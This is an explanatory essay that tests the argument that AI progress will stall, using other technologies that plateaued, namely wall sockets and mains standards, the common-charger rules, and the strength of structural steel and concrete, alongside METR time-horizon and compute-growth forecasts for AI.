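# Technologies that stalled after rapid progress, and what they imply for AI

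## The argument from stalled technologies

A technology stalls, or plateaus, when a performance metric that had been rising, such as top speed, strength or efficiency, barely rises for a period of years. Wall sockets, structural steel, the efficiency of steam power stations, the speed of aircraft and the clock speed of processors all improved fast for a time and have since changed slowly or hardly at all. People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will keep improving at its present rate often cite these examples, arguing that AI may stall as these technologies did.

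Willems (2025) makes this argument about technology in general in *Beyond the Plateau*. He says engineers have already optimised data-centre cooling, solar-panel performance, rocket-engine thrust and transistor density so far that only marginal gains remain. He adds that in many fields each new generation costs more and delivers less. He thinks a general slowdown is far more plausible than an AI that improves itself without limit, and he calls a plateau inevitable.

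The precedents come partly from an older debate about economic stagnation. Crawford (2020), in *Is progress slowing down?*, summarises the pessimists' case that most fields apart from computing have seen only modest gains, and that today's cars, planes, factories and antibiotics are improved versions of what people had in 1960. Being part of computing does not guarantee that AI will keep improving, since processor clock speed levelled off.

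### Three versions of the argument

The argument can mean that progress in AI must end some day, that it will end soon, or that it will end before AI reaches some level that matters. People shift between these claims, though each needs different evidence.

Progress must eventually end if any input it depends on is finite, and hardly anyone disputes this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post written against the use of this argument in AI debates, grants that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves) is technically true. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, which takes the other side, assumes that everybody will accept the point and asks when the curve for AI will flatten. The point can't settle the debate, because it is consistent with AI progress stopping next year or in a century.

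Anyone who claims that progress will end soon needs to say when, and needs a mechanism to support that date. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster can work out roughly when an epidemic's case count will level off by knowing how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can catch it. For AI, a forecaster would have to name an input, measure how much of it remains and show that developers cannot substitute something else. Willems names candidates, including power grids, leading-edge chip factories and data centres, but gives no dates for them. Without a mechanism, a forecaster can fall back on the base rate, meaning how often progress has stopped in comparable past cases, or on the Lindy rule, a rule of thumb that a process of unknown mechanism will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. A list of stalled technologies does not supply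 a base rate, because it leaves out the technologies that kept improving.

A claim that progress will end below some level that matters needs an estimate of the ceiling, a description of that level, and a common unit for comparing the two, but it does not need a date. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* partly meets these requirements. It predicts that the limits will take hold once AI reaches the human level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". If a magnitude means a factor of ten, the range runs from a tenth of human knowledge to ten times human knowledge, a hundredfold span. An AI that stopped at either end would fit the prediction, yet most of the dispute about AI's consequences concerns levels between those two.

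The level a technology reaches depends on how fast it improves as well as on when it stalls. A fast trend that stops within three years can pass an important level that a slow one does not reach in thirty.

### What those who expect further progress claim

Most extrapolations of AI progress extend a few years ahead. The best-known comes from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second decisions to projects of about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, then tested AI models on the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against task length, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a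 one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month. Their 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a date as early as the start of 2027 if the faster trend of 2024–2025 held. Reaching 167 hours would take a 200-fold increase, which is fewer than eight doublings.

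Models have since covered much of that distance. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extrapolates the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours and follows METR's rule of excluding models whose horizon exceeds 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes less than three and a half doublings. Anyone who thinks AI will stall before it can do a month's software work must therefore expect the stall to come within those few doublings.

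These projections assume that the trend continues. Their error bars can mislead readers because they don't include the probability that the trend breaks, which is the point in dispute. The interval that Kwa and colleagues give comes mainly from their limited set of tasks and the variation between runs, and they warn that real forecasts will have larger errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing, and its bands reflect variation among models. Kwa and colleagues discuss changes in the trend only qualitatively. They expect limits on computing power to slow the growth somewhat and AI's own contribution to AI research to speed it up.

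Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, extrapolates from training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, rather than from a measure of ability. In his MIT Technology Review article *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, Suleyman (2026) states that the largest training runs have grown from roughly 10¹⁴ operations in 2010 to more than 10²⁶, a trillionfold increase. (He calls this quantity training data, but operations are a unit of compute.) He writes that sceptics keep predicting limits and keep being wrong. He expects roughly another thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, by the end of 2028.

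The growth rates he gives support the figure. He says the compute behind leading models is growing fivefold a year and the capacity of leading laboratories nearly fourfold, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Over the 33 months from April 2026 to the end of 2028, those rates would multiply effective compute by between 750 and 1,400, depending on which of the two compute rates is used. But this growth will make AI more capable only if performance keeps improving with compute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), that performance keeps growing "somewhat predictably" with the compute and data that companies put in. If that relationship weakened, Suleyman's forecast could come true while AI stalled. Both men help run companies that sell AI, which is a reason to check their premises but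 not to reject them.

### Exponential and logistic curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, for example by two every year. The standard model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The constant k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the inflection point, when f reaches half of L and the curve stops getting steeper. The relative growth rate of f is k(1 − f/L). When f is much smaller than L, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As f approaches L, that term and the growth rate both approach zero. Epidemics grow roughly this way because each new case leaves fewer people to infect.

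Early on, the logistic curve almost coincides with the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The percentage by which it falls below that exponential exactly equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached, so at 2% of the ceiling it is 2% below. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year indefinitely with two logistic curves that start out growing at the same rate, one with a ceiling about a thousand times higher than the other.

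| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,024 | Shortfall from the exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.98 | 0.4% | 4.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 5.9% | 64.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 | 20% | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 | 80% | 4,080 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 964 | 94% | 16,132 |

By year six, an observer has seen six doublings, or very nearly, and the three columns differ by about 6% at most. Four years later, the lower curve is at half the value of the exponential. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect a 6% gap. Kwa and colleagues, for example, show that their conclusion would survive a tenfold error. For the same reason, S-curves fitted to AI data while growth is still steep can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

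The table is equally a problem for those who expect progress to continue. Exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, but the curve with the low ceiling also looked straight until about year six, so a straight line through past data is no evidence that the ceiling is far off. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that forecast technologies by extending a fitted curve. They note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve and that forecasters have no generally accepted best method. Choosing a curve requires knowledge of what drives the growth and what could exhaust it.

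### Stacked S-curves

Correctly forecasting that one technology will level off may be of little help in predicting the longer trend. According to Crawford, every technology follows an S-curve if it is defined "narrowly enough", and growth over centuries comes from many layered S-curves. As one technology levels off, money and talent move to the next. Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and arrives a decade later. The best available performance then rises about tenfold every decade, even though each technology stalls.

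Crawford's main illustration is electricity, which grew rapidly from the 1880s and levelled off in the early twentieth century once power and lighting had spread across the United States. This curve tracks adoption, which has a ceiling known in advance: the number of homes and businesses. The ceiling on a performance metric is usually harder to locate. The airspeed record is a closer parallel to AI. Astral Codex Ten interprets it as the product of three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. After the last generation, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record has stood since. Stacking successive technologies therefore explains how growth can outlast any one of them, but it does not guarantee that another will follow.

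### A metric, a design and a field

The airspeed record also shows why it matters whether a design, a metric or a whole field has stalled. A design stalls when engineers have got nearly all they can out of it, as happened with the propeller engine. A metric stalls when no design raises it any further. Saying that a whole field has stalled is a much stronger claim, and harder to establish, because progress must have stopped on every measure that users care about.

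A metric can stall abruptly while its field continues to do well. AI Impacts, a research project that has compiled long records of technological performance, finds that lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. This is a doubling about every six months, slightly faster than METR's long-run figure for AI. The record stopped rising in 1976 and did not rise again for 19 years. During those years, lasers went into compact-disc players and long-distance telephone lines.

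The metrics of AI call for the same care. Scores on a test marked out of 100 must level off as models approach full marks, even if the models keep improving, and Kwa and colleagues observe that models are reaching that point faster and faster. They devised the time horizon partly to avoid this problem. It has no upper bound, since a system that could do every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. But the measurement still depends on which tasks are used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on what are now 228 tasks, finds that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to its difficulty for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A bend in the graph of time horizons could therefore reflect the tasks as well as the models. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, and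 METR's paper had been retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by the time the NeurIPS conference published it.

Within AI, designs may already be levelling off and being replaced by new ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth in the horizon since 2024 may come from a newer style of training, in which developers reward a model for completing long tasks. They allow that this could be a one-time boost, after which the horizon would grow more slowly until another advance took over.

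The precedents that people cite against AI fall at different points on this scale. A country's standard plug and socket is a single design. Top speed for aircraft and clock speed for processors are metrics, and both technologies kept improving in other ways after those metrics levelled off. Anyone who argues from these precedents that AI as a field will stop has to show that no other design or measure of progress would take over.

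## Wall sockets and mains standards

Wall sockets developed quickly from the 1880s to about 1950 and have changed little since. They have no obvious performance metric, so the evidence of the stall is that a British or German plug from the 1950s still fits a socket installed today. Engineers have since created better designs, but the old ones survive because of the installed base, meaning all the equipment already in use that a new design must work with or replace.

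### From lamp holders to national standards

When electricity first reached houses in the 1880s, people used it mainly for lighting, and the lamp holder was often the only place to connect anything. Owners of early fans, irons and curling tongs took out the bulb and connected the appliance in its place. Thomas Tayler Smith of London patented a connector for flexible cords in 1882, and British shops had two-pin plugs and wall sockets by 1885.

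Rival designs then multiplied. In the United States, Harvey Hubbell patented a plug in 1904 that detached from a base screwed into the lamp holder. He started with round pins, changed to two flat blades set in line, and in 1912 made the blades parallel, as they still are on American plugs. Other manufacturers copied his dimensions, and in 1919 he asked a court to stop them and lost. According to evidence in that case, the American market in 1915 had 15 to 20 types of blade and 15 to 30 types of socket, and one maker's products did not fit another's. Some firms sold sockets with T-shaped slots, which took both of Hubbell's blade arrangements.

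The next improvement was earthing, a third connection that carries current safely to the ground if a fault makes the metal case of an appliance live. The London firm A. P. Lundberg & Sons was selling an earthed plug by 1911. In 1915 George Knapp, working for Hubbell's company, applied for a patent on a plug whose earth pin was longer than the others, so that it made contact first. His socket did not accept the two-pin plugs people already owned. Americans abandoned it, and the earthed sockets they use now accept the older plugs. Australia, Argentina and China still use Knapp's pattern.

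National standards followed. The German Schuko system, with two round pins and earth contacts at the sides, dates from about 1925. Britain published BS 1363 in 1947, while planning to rebuild after the war. Its plug has three rectangular pins, and the earth pin opens shutters over the live holes. The plug also contains a fuse, because British electricians had begun to wire many sockets on a single loop of cable behind a 30-amp fuse. A fuse that size would let a thin lamp cord overheat, so each plug needed a smaller one.

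International agreement came too late. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide electrical standards, set up a committee on the subject in 1934, but it met only twice before the Second World War. In 1951 a European body published CEE 7, a standard that described the plugs and sockets then in use on the continent without choosing between them. About 20 types remain in common use around the world, and the IEC publishes a country-by-country catalogue of them (IEC, 2015).

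### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when a standard persists because changing it costs more than any single user would gain. Manufacturers fit plugs that match their customers' sockets, and builders install sockets that match the appliances in the shops. Each appliance sold and each house wired therefore gives manufacturers and builders another reason to choose the same design.

Suppose that Europe has 200 million households with 40 sockets each, and that a new socket costs €15. Replacing the sockets would cost each household €600, and replacing all eight billion would cost €120 billion. A household that switched alone would gain nothing, because none of its appliances would fit the new sockets and no shop would sell any that did, so it would need an adaptor for everything. If a manufacturer switched alone, nobody could plug in its appliances.

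None of this settles whether everyone should switch together. If a common socket were worth €1,000 to each household once all of them had it, a coordinated change would leave Europeans €80 billion better off, but no household would want to go first, so a government could do good by ordering the change. If the common socket were worth only €50 to each household, the same order would waste €110 billion. Without an order, the design would stay the same for decades in both cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of the benefit as well as the cost.

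### Attempts to change the socket

In 1986 the IEC published IEC 60906-1, a standard for a plug and socket that it hoped many countries would adopt. The design improves on older ones. Two of its sockets fit in the space of one German or British socket, and its plug can carry 16 amps, compared with 13 for the much larger British plug. The sockets have shutters, and the earth pin connects first.

Few countries have adopted the IEC standard. South Africa did so in 1993 and made it the preferred type for new installations in 2013. In 2016 its standards bureau said the changeover could take up to 50 years. Brazil based a national standard on the IEC design in 1998, but chose different pin sizes and did not require shutters. This added another system, although the IEC standard was meant to reduce the number. Paraguay adopted the IEC version unchanged in 2022 on a voluntary basis, and by March 2025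 there was no sign that builders were commonly installing it.

The IEC also discouraged what might have been the easiest transition, a socket that takes both its own plug and most European plugs. Manufacturers could make such a socket because the live and neutral pins are the same distance apart on both. But the standard advises against it because it could also accept plugs from other countries that do not work safely in it.

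The European Union has considered a common socket more than once. In the 1990s it asked CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, to devise one. The delegates could not agree and gave up in 1995. By then, CENELEC had forecast that converting Europe's homes, offices and factories would cost about $125 billion.

An Italian who had moved to Britain later revived the idea, suggesting IEC 60906-1 for the whole EU. The REFIT Platform, a group of government representatives and other interested parties that advised the European Commission on EU rules, rejected it in its *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017). The platform estimated that replacing sockets and the matching plugs would cost €100 billion and create some 700,000 tons of electrical waste. It expected the old and new systems to coexist for more than 75 years.

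The platform does not explain how it calculated the €100 billion, but the figure is close to CENELEC's and to the illustration above. Spread over 75 years and 200 million households, it comes to less than €7 per household per year, which Europeans could afford if they wanted the change.

The main argument against changing is that it would bring little benefit. The REFIT Platform considered all the national systems safe and saw no evident gain in safety from changing them, even if governments paid to speed up the transition. The transition itself could be dangerous. The platform warned that long-term use of adaptors raises the risk of accidents, and one government expected more deaths and electric shocks while homes were being rewired. None of the 16 governments that commented asked for full harmonisation.

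One government did point out that manufacturers would no longer have to make the same product with several different plugs, and that people would eventually use fewer adaptors. The platform did not estimate the value of either benefit, so its opinion is not a full comparison of costs and benefits. It makes the €50 situation look more likely than the €1,000 one but does not prove it.

Europeans have also gained some of the benefits of a common socket without replacing the sockets they have. A plug called CEE 7/7 fits both German and French sockets, although the two connect to earth differently. The slim two-pin Europlug, for appliances that draw little current, fits most sockets in Europe outside Britain, Ireland, Malta and Cyprus. Since people replace appliances far more often than wiring, a versatile plug spreads much faster than a new socket. These plugs also leave less to gain from adopting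 a common socket.

Even shared safety rules are contentious. The EU's Low Voltage Directive covers most mains equipment but not household plugs and sockets. In a survey for the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Low Voltage Directive 2014/35/EU* (2021), 80 respondents wanted to include them and 70 did not. Manufacturers were almost evenly split, with 36 in favour and 38 against.

### Voltage and frequency

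Voltage and frequency are harder to change than sockets, because a change affects the appliances as well as their plugs. Mains current alternates, and its frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Early electricity companies used many frequencies, and they were slow to switch because they had already bought equipment for one of them. Most of the world now uses 50 Hz, usually at 220–240 volts, while the Americas and a few Asian countries mostly use 60 Hz, usually at 100–127 volts.

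The speed of many motors depends on the supply frequency. A synchronous motor, which turns in step with the supply, makes 120f/p revolutions a minute, where f is the frequency and p is the number of magnetic poles. A four-pole motor runs at 1,500 revolutions a minute on 50 Hz and at 1,800 on 60 Hz. If a country switched from 50 to 60 Hz, machines with such motors would run 20% too fast until somebody changed the gearing or the motor.

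Japan has both frequencies because in the 1890s Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 Hz, while Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60 Hz. The east of the country still uses 50 Hz and the west 60 Hz. Converter stations join the two halves by turning alternating current into direct current and then back into alternating current at the other frequency. The Shin-Shinano station opened its first converter in 1977 and a second in 1992. Another station, Higashi-Shimizu, can transfer up to 300 megawatts, about a third of one per cent of Japan's average demand in 2024. When the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident shut down power stations in the east, the converters could bring only about one gigawatt from the west. Lock-in did serious harm in this case, and Japan has responded by building more converters and keeping both frequencies.

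European countries dealt with their different voltages by redefining the standard. Continental suppliers had provided 220 volts and British ones 240. In the mid-1990s both adopted a nominal 230 volts, with tolerances wide enough to include what they were already supplying. British suppliers could deliver about 216 to 253 volts, and continental ones about 207 to 244. Manufacturers could then design one appliance for the whole range, and suppliers did not have to rebuild their networks.

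In *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988), the economists Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn used the rivalry between direct and alternating current in the late nineteenth century to study how converters affect competition between standards. Low-voltage direct current could not be sent far without heavy losses. Alternating current could be sent further because transformers raised its voltage for transmission and lowered it again for use. But companies had already laid direct-current networks in city centres, and their customers had bought direct-current motors.

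The rotary converter, a machine that converts between alternating and direct current, allowed the two systems to coexist. A company could generate alternating current in a large, distant power station and convert it in the city to direct current for the old network. Nobody had to scrap working equipment, and alternating current could take over gradually as new customers connected to it directly. David and Bunn call such devices gateways because they let incompatible systems work as one. The last direct-current customers in New York kept their supply until 2007.

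Gateways weaken lock-in by letting a new technology grow without first replacing the old one, as the rotary converter did for alternating current. They also strengthen it by making incompatibility easier to tolerate. A traveller with a €5 adaptor has little reason to campaign for a common socket. Most phone and laptop chargers now accept 100 to 240 volts at 50 or 60 Hz, so a traveller with a phone is likely to notice only the difference in pin shape.

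### The common charger

Chargers for phones and other small devices once had many incompatible connectors too, but here the EU did impose a standard. Phone makers had agreed in 2009 to use micro-USB, and many later moved to its successor, USB-C. In January 2020 the European Parliament called for the urgent adoption of a common charger, according to the legislative monitoring site EU Monitor. A study for the Commission found no option that was best for both consumers and the environment, and noted that the market was already converging on USB-C, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission impact assessment study suggests making USB-C connectors mandatory*.

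The EU passed its law in 2022, and the European Commission's report on *market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) describes its progress. The law has required a USB-C socket on new phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other devices that charge by cable since December 2024, and on new laptops since April 2026. In October 2025 the Commission adopted a further regulation that will require most chargers to have at least one USB-C port and a detachable cable from December 2028. Some products, such as chargers for wet places, are exempt.

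The 2026 report proposes seven more candidates, including smartwatches, game controllers, personal drones and virtual-reality headsets. Adding them would require a further legal act. The report's estimates imply that consumers would save about €78 million a year in total and manufacturers would pay about €33 million. The Commission left out electric toothbrushes because moisture can short-circuit the closely spaced contacts of a USB-C socket.

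These sums are much smaller than the €100 billion for wall sockets, mainly because the law applies only to new devices. People replace a phone every few years, so old connectors disappear without anyone having to remove them. Many manufacturers had also switched already. By 2023, 11 of the 17 drones that the Commission's researchers examined had USB-C, though only 4 of the 63 wearable devices did. The charger is also a gateway between the national wall socket and the phone, and Europe could standardise the phone connection because it did not try to change the wall socket as well.

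Compatibility is still imperfect. The European Commission reports that more than 60% of device owners had trouble at least once with a charger other than the one supplied. Some products with a USB-C socket do not follow the full specification.

A compulsory connector might also become the next design that nobody can change. So far, its performance has kept rising without a change of shape. A revision of USB Power Delivery, the rules that devices and chargers use to agree on voltage and power, raised the maximum from 100 to 240 watts, which the Commission dates to 2022. A technology that needs a different connector, or none, would be a greater test. EU Monitor notes that, according to the Commission's own study, a breakthrough in wireless charging could undermine the case for a common connector. The law requires the Commission to review the market regularly and lets it add or remove products,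 but nobody knows whether it would act quickly if something better appeared.

### How much the fixed design has cost

An ordinary socket has little performance left to gain. If the contacts between plug and socket have a total resistance of ten milliohms, an appliance drawing 13 amps at 230 volts loses 1.7 watts there out of nearly 3,000. A perfect socket would therefore save less than a tenth of one per cent of the power. A new design could be smaller, safer or more convenient, but it could not make the appliance work noticeably better.

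Low voltage is a larger drawback. An ordinary American socket supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts, so an American kettle takes at least two-thirds longer to boil than a British one drawing 3,000 watts. That inconvenience would hardly persuade a country to replace its appliances. Equipment that needs much more power, such as a large cooker or an electric-car charger, usually has its own circuit, so the other sockets can stay as they are.

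Appliances went on improving while the socket stayed the same. A socket that powered a valve radio in 1950 could later supply a colour television, a personal computer or a phone charger. Manufacturers could redesign appliances without anyone having to rewire a house, and households could buy them one at a time. The fixed socket's contribution is hard to measure because there is no country that kept changing its sockets to compare against. The American market of 1915, with its dozens of mismatched parts, suggests that continued change would have been expensive.

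Safety has also improved, mostly without changes to the dimensions of plugs and sockets. Since the 1980s, Britain has required plugs to have insulating sleeves on their live and neutral pins, which keep fingers off live metal when a plug is half inserted. Since 2013, Switzerland has allowed imports of its common 10-amp plugs only if the pins are sleeved. Most countries have stopped installing the old unearthed continental sockets or are phasing them out. The REFIT Platform thought that further gains would come from enforcement. About 1,000 of the 18,909 dangerous-product alerts that EU countries issued over ten years concerned unsafe plugs or adaptors, and the platform wanted governments to spend more on keeping such products out of shops.

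Wall sockets are therefore weak evidence that technologies tend to run out of improvements. Engineers produced a better design in 1986, but most countries declined to pay for it because the old one worked well enough. AI would stall in a similar way only if switching systems were expensive and a better system offered users little over the one they had.

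## Structural steel and concrete

Engineers can measure the properties of steel and concrete exactly, and each property has changed at its own pace. Steel became far cheaper between the 1850s and 1900. Its strength has risen slowly since then, and its stiffness has not risen at all. The records for the tallest structure and the longest bridge span have advanced in jumps, decades apart.

### Cheap steel and the first skyscrapers

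Until the 1850s, steelmakers packed iron bars in charcoal and heated them for days so that carbon would soak into the metal. In 1856 Henry Bessemer patented a process that blew air through molten iron. The oxygen burned away the excess carbon, and the heat from the burning kept the metal liquid without extra fuel. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress*, a blog essay, Bessemer's process shortened steelmaking from weeks to 30 minutes and cut the cost of steel by 80%.

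American rail prices fit that figure. Steel rails sold for about $166 a ton in 1867 and about $18 in 1898. Other prices fell by roughly half over the same years, so the real price of rails fell by about four-fifths. The decline then stopped, and from 1901 to 1915 the large producers kept the price fixed at $28 a ton. Weak competition therefore explains that plateau at least as well as any technical limit.

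The open-hearth furnace, which engineers developed in the 1860s, took several hours per batch. But it could melt scrap, and workers had time to test the metal and correct it. By 1908 American mills were making more steel this way than by the Bessemer process.

Cheap steel let builders put up taller buildings. The Monadnock Building in Chicago, finished in 1891, has 16 storeys resting on brick walls about 1.8 metres thick at the base. A steel frame carries the weight on slender columns instead. Chicago's Home Insurance Building, an early metal-framed tower, was about 42 metres high in 1885. The Empire State Building reached 381 metres in 1931, a ninefold increase in 46 years.

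Reinforced concrete arrived a little later. Concrete resists crushing well but cracks easily when pulled, so builders cast steel bars into the parts that will be stretched. *Excess Capacity in Historic American Reinforced Concrete Floors* (Friedman, 2020) dates its development in the United States almost entirely to after 1900. The Ingalls Building, a 16-storey concrete tower, opened in Cincinnati in 1903. Rival designs multiplied, as they had with early plugs. Many early reinforcing bars belonged to patented systems that their manufacturers installed, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2014). Bars with ridges that grip the concrete became standard only in the late 1920s, and they did not work as well as today's until the late 1940s.

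### Strength since 1900

Engineers usually rate structural steel by its yield strength, the stress at which it stretches permanently. They rate concrete by its compressive strength, the stress that crushes it. The unit for both is the megapascal (MPa), which is one million newtons per square metre.

The best figures with dates come from guides for engineers assessing old structures. *Material Properties for Existing Structures* (2025), from California's transport department (Caltrans), gives the minimum strengths to assume when a bridge's records are missing. For recent steel, the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2003) describes the grade now used for most American I-beams.

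| Material and period | Strength (MPa) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, before 1905 | 179 | Caltrans |
| Steel, 1905–1936 | 207 | Caltrans |
| Steel, 1936–1963 | 228 | Caltrans |
| Steel, after 1963 | 248 | Caltrans |
| Steel I-beams, by 2003 | 345 | AISC |
| Concrete, most structural work in 1916 | 5.5–15 | Friedman |
| Concrete, before 1960 | 17 | Caltrans |
| Concrete, from 1960 | 21 | Caltrans |

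The minimum strength of ordinary steel has therefore not quite doubled in about a century, growing well under 1% a year. The rise was also uneven. An American guide to strengthening buildings against earthquakes, distributed by the hazard-reduction programme NEHRP, lists a minimum of 241 MPa for medium-grade building steel in 1900 but only 193 MPa for the structural steel of 1909–1923. The strength of ordinary steel never improved quickly, so it is a poor example of fast progress that stopped, although the price of steel did fall quickly.

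The minimum yield strength had stood at 248 MPa for more than 30 years before it jumped to 345, and the increase was partly accidental. From the 1970s, American mills made beams from more and more scrap, which AISC reports raised the yield strength. By the 1990s, beams sold as 248 MPa steel were usually much stronger than that. A new specification then raised the minimum to reflect this, and within five years it had replaced the old one for I-beams. The stronger beams also cost less, because mills rolled so many of them.

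The table's later values for concrete are cautious defaults. Caltrans expects about 34 MPa from old structural concrete in good condition, partly because concrete keeps hardening for years. Much of the early gain in strength came from changes in the cement. *Changes in Characteristics of Portland Cement as Exhibited by Laboratory Tests* (1952) reports that between 1904 and 1950 manufacturers ground cement finer and increased the share of its main strength-giving compound, mostly between 1926 and 1940. Engineers today typically specify 25 to 40 MPa for ordinary building concrete, two to three times the usual strength in 1916.

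### Why stronger steel often saves nothing

Stiffness, a separate property from strength, determines how far a beam bends under a load it can safely carry. Engineers measure it by the elastic modulus, which is about 200 gigapascals (GPa) for steel. The American concrete codes that Friedman compares used values for steel of 200 GPa in 1916, 207 in 1936 and 200 again in 1963. Even for the cast iron in older buildings, NEHRP gives 172 GPa.

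Metallurgists can make steel several times stronger but not noticeably stiffer, because its stiffness, or elastic modulus, depends on how strongly the bonds between iron atoms resist stretching. Ordinary structural steel is nearly all iron, and heat treatment rearranges its crystals without altering those bonds.

This matters because floors must not sag too far. If a beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the middle sags by

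δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

Here w is the load per metre, L is the span, and I measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending. Yield strength does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a beam spans 10 metres, carries 10 kilonewtons per metre and may sag by at most 1/360 of its span, or 28 millimetres. It needs a second moment of area, I, of at least 2.34 × 10⁻⁴ m⁴, roughly that of a standard I-beam 400 millimetres deep. The greatest stress in such a beam is 107 MPa. A traditional rule lets designers load steel to 60% of its yield strength, which is 149 MPa for 248 MPa steel. The beam is already stronger than it needs to be, so switching to 345 MPa steel would not reduce its size.

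Combining the formulas for sag and bending stress shows when sag is the deciding constraint. A beam of depth h and length L reaches the 1/360 limit at a stress of 4.8E(h/L)/360, or about 2,670 × h/L MPa. With 248 MPa steel, sag decides the design of beams more than about 18 times as long as they are deep. With 345 MPa steel, the threshold falls to about 13. (Designers often apply the limit only to sag caused by people and furniture, not by the weight of the floor, which raises both thresholds.) Each gain in strength therefore leaves fewer beams that could benefit from the next one.

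The same modulus sets the load at which a slender column buckles, which is π²EI/L² for a column hinged at both ends. Extra strength helps most in short, heavily loaded columns and in cables, which cannot buckle because they carry only tension.

Designers can still improve I by rearranging the same amount of metal. In the 1960s the engineer Fazlur Khan moved the bracing of tall buildings to the outside walls, so that the whole tower resisted the wind like a hollow tube. His John Hancock Center in Chicago used about 145 kilograms of steel per square metre of floor, 30% less than the Empire State Building's 206 or so, although the steel itself was no stiffer.

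Concrete is less constrained because its stiffness increases with its strength, though more slowly. The 1963 American code treated concrete's elastic modulus as proportional to the square root of its compressive strength, so concrete four times as strong would be about twice as stiff.

### Toughness, cost and codes

Steel is far weaker than its physical limit. Metal yields when defects in its crystals, called dislocations, slide through it, which takes far less force than shifting whole layers of atoms at once. In the 1950s, researchers at General Electric grew hair-thin iron crystals with almost no defects, and the strongest withstood about 13,000 MPa. Ordinary structural steel yields at about one-fortieth of that. Builders use this weaker steel by choice, since wire-makers have reached about 2,000 MPa in bridge cables.

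One reason is toughness, the ability to resist the growth of a crack. Metallurgists usually strengthen steel by putting obstacles in the way of dislocations. But the same sliding lets metal at the tip of a crack stretch and blunt it. For a simple crack in a wide plate, the greatest half-length that the plate can tolerate is

a = K² / (πσ²)

where K is the steel's toughness and σ the stress. If an engineer doubles the stress to make use of stronger steel, the tolerable crack shrinks to a quarter of its former length. If the stronger steel is also half as tough, it shrinks to a sixteenth.

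Stronger grades also stretch less before they break. *Properties of Structural Steels and Effects of Steelmaking and Fabrication*, a handbook chapter, lists a 248 MPa grade that must stretch by at least 20% over a standard eight-inch length and a 448 MPa grade that must stretch by only 15%. The stronger grade is listed only in plates up to 32 millimetres thick, compared with 200 millimetres for the weaker one. The chapter also lists a maximum yield strength of 448 MPa for the common 345 MPa beam steel. In an earthquake, engineers want beams to bend before their joints break, and a beam stronger than they assumed could break the joints first.

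Making the crystals smaller improves both strength and toughness, so the trade-off is not absolute. In Caltrans's list of bridge steels, plate of 379 MPa was available by 1935 and plate of 690 MPa by 1977, but the strongest grade listed for 2017 was still 690 MPa. Some of the effort went into other properties, and in the 1990s American steelmakers and highway engineers developed new versions of these grades that were tougher and easier to weld.

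Cost also matters. If a steel is 39% stronger and costs 10% more, each unit of strength costs about a fifth less, but a designer whose beam is limited by sag pays the extra 10% without any benefit. Even where strength does count, the frame is only part of a building's cost. If steel made up a tenth of the total, cutting its cost by a fifth would save 2%. Extra strength also does little for welded joints under repeated loads, which fatigue at about the same stress in strong steel as in weak steel.

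Building codes also slowed change. New York's 1901 code allowed so little stress in concrete that designers had to seek exemptions, and the city did not fix this until 1916. Engineers used the national recommendations of 1916 for about 25 years with only minor changes, a period Friedman describes as a plateau for design but not for research. A more accurate method of calculation appeared in an appendix to the American concrete code in 1956. It became the main method in 1971, and the old one stayed in the code until 2002.

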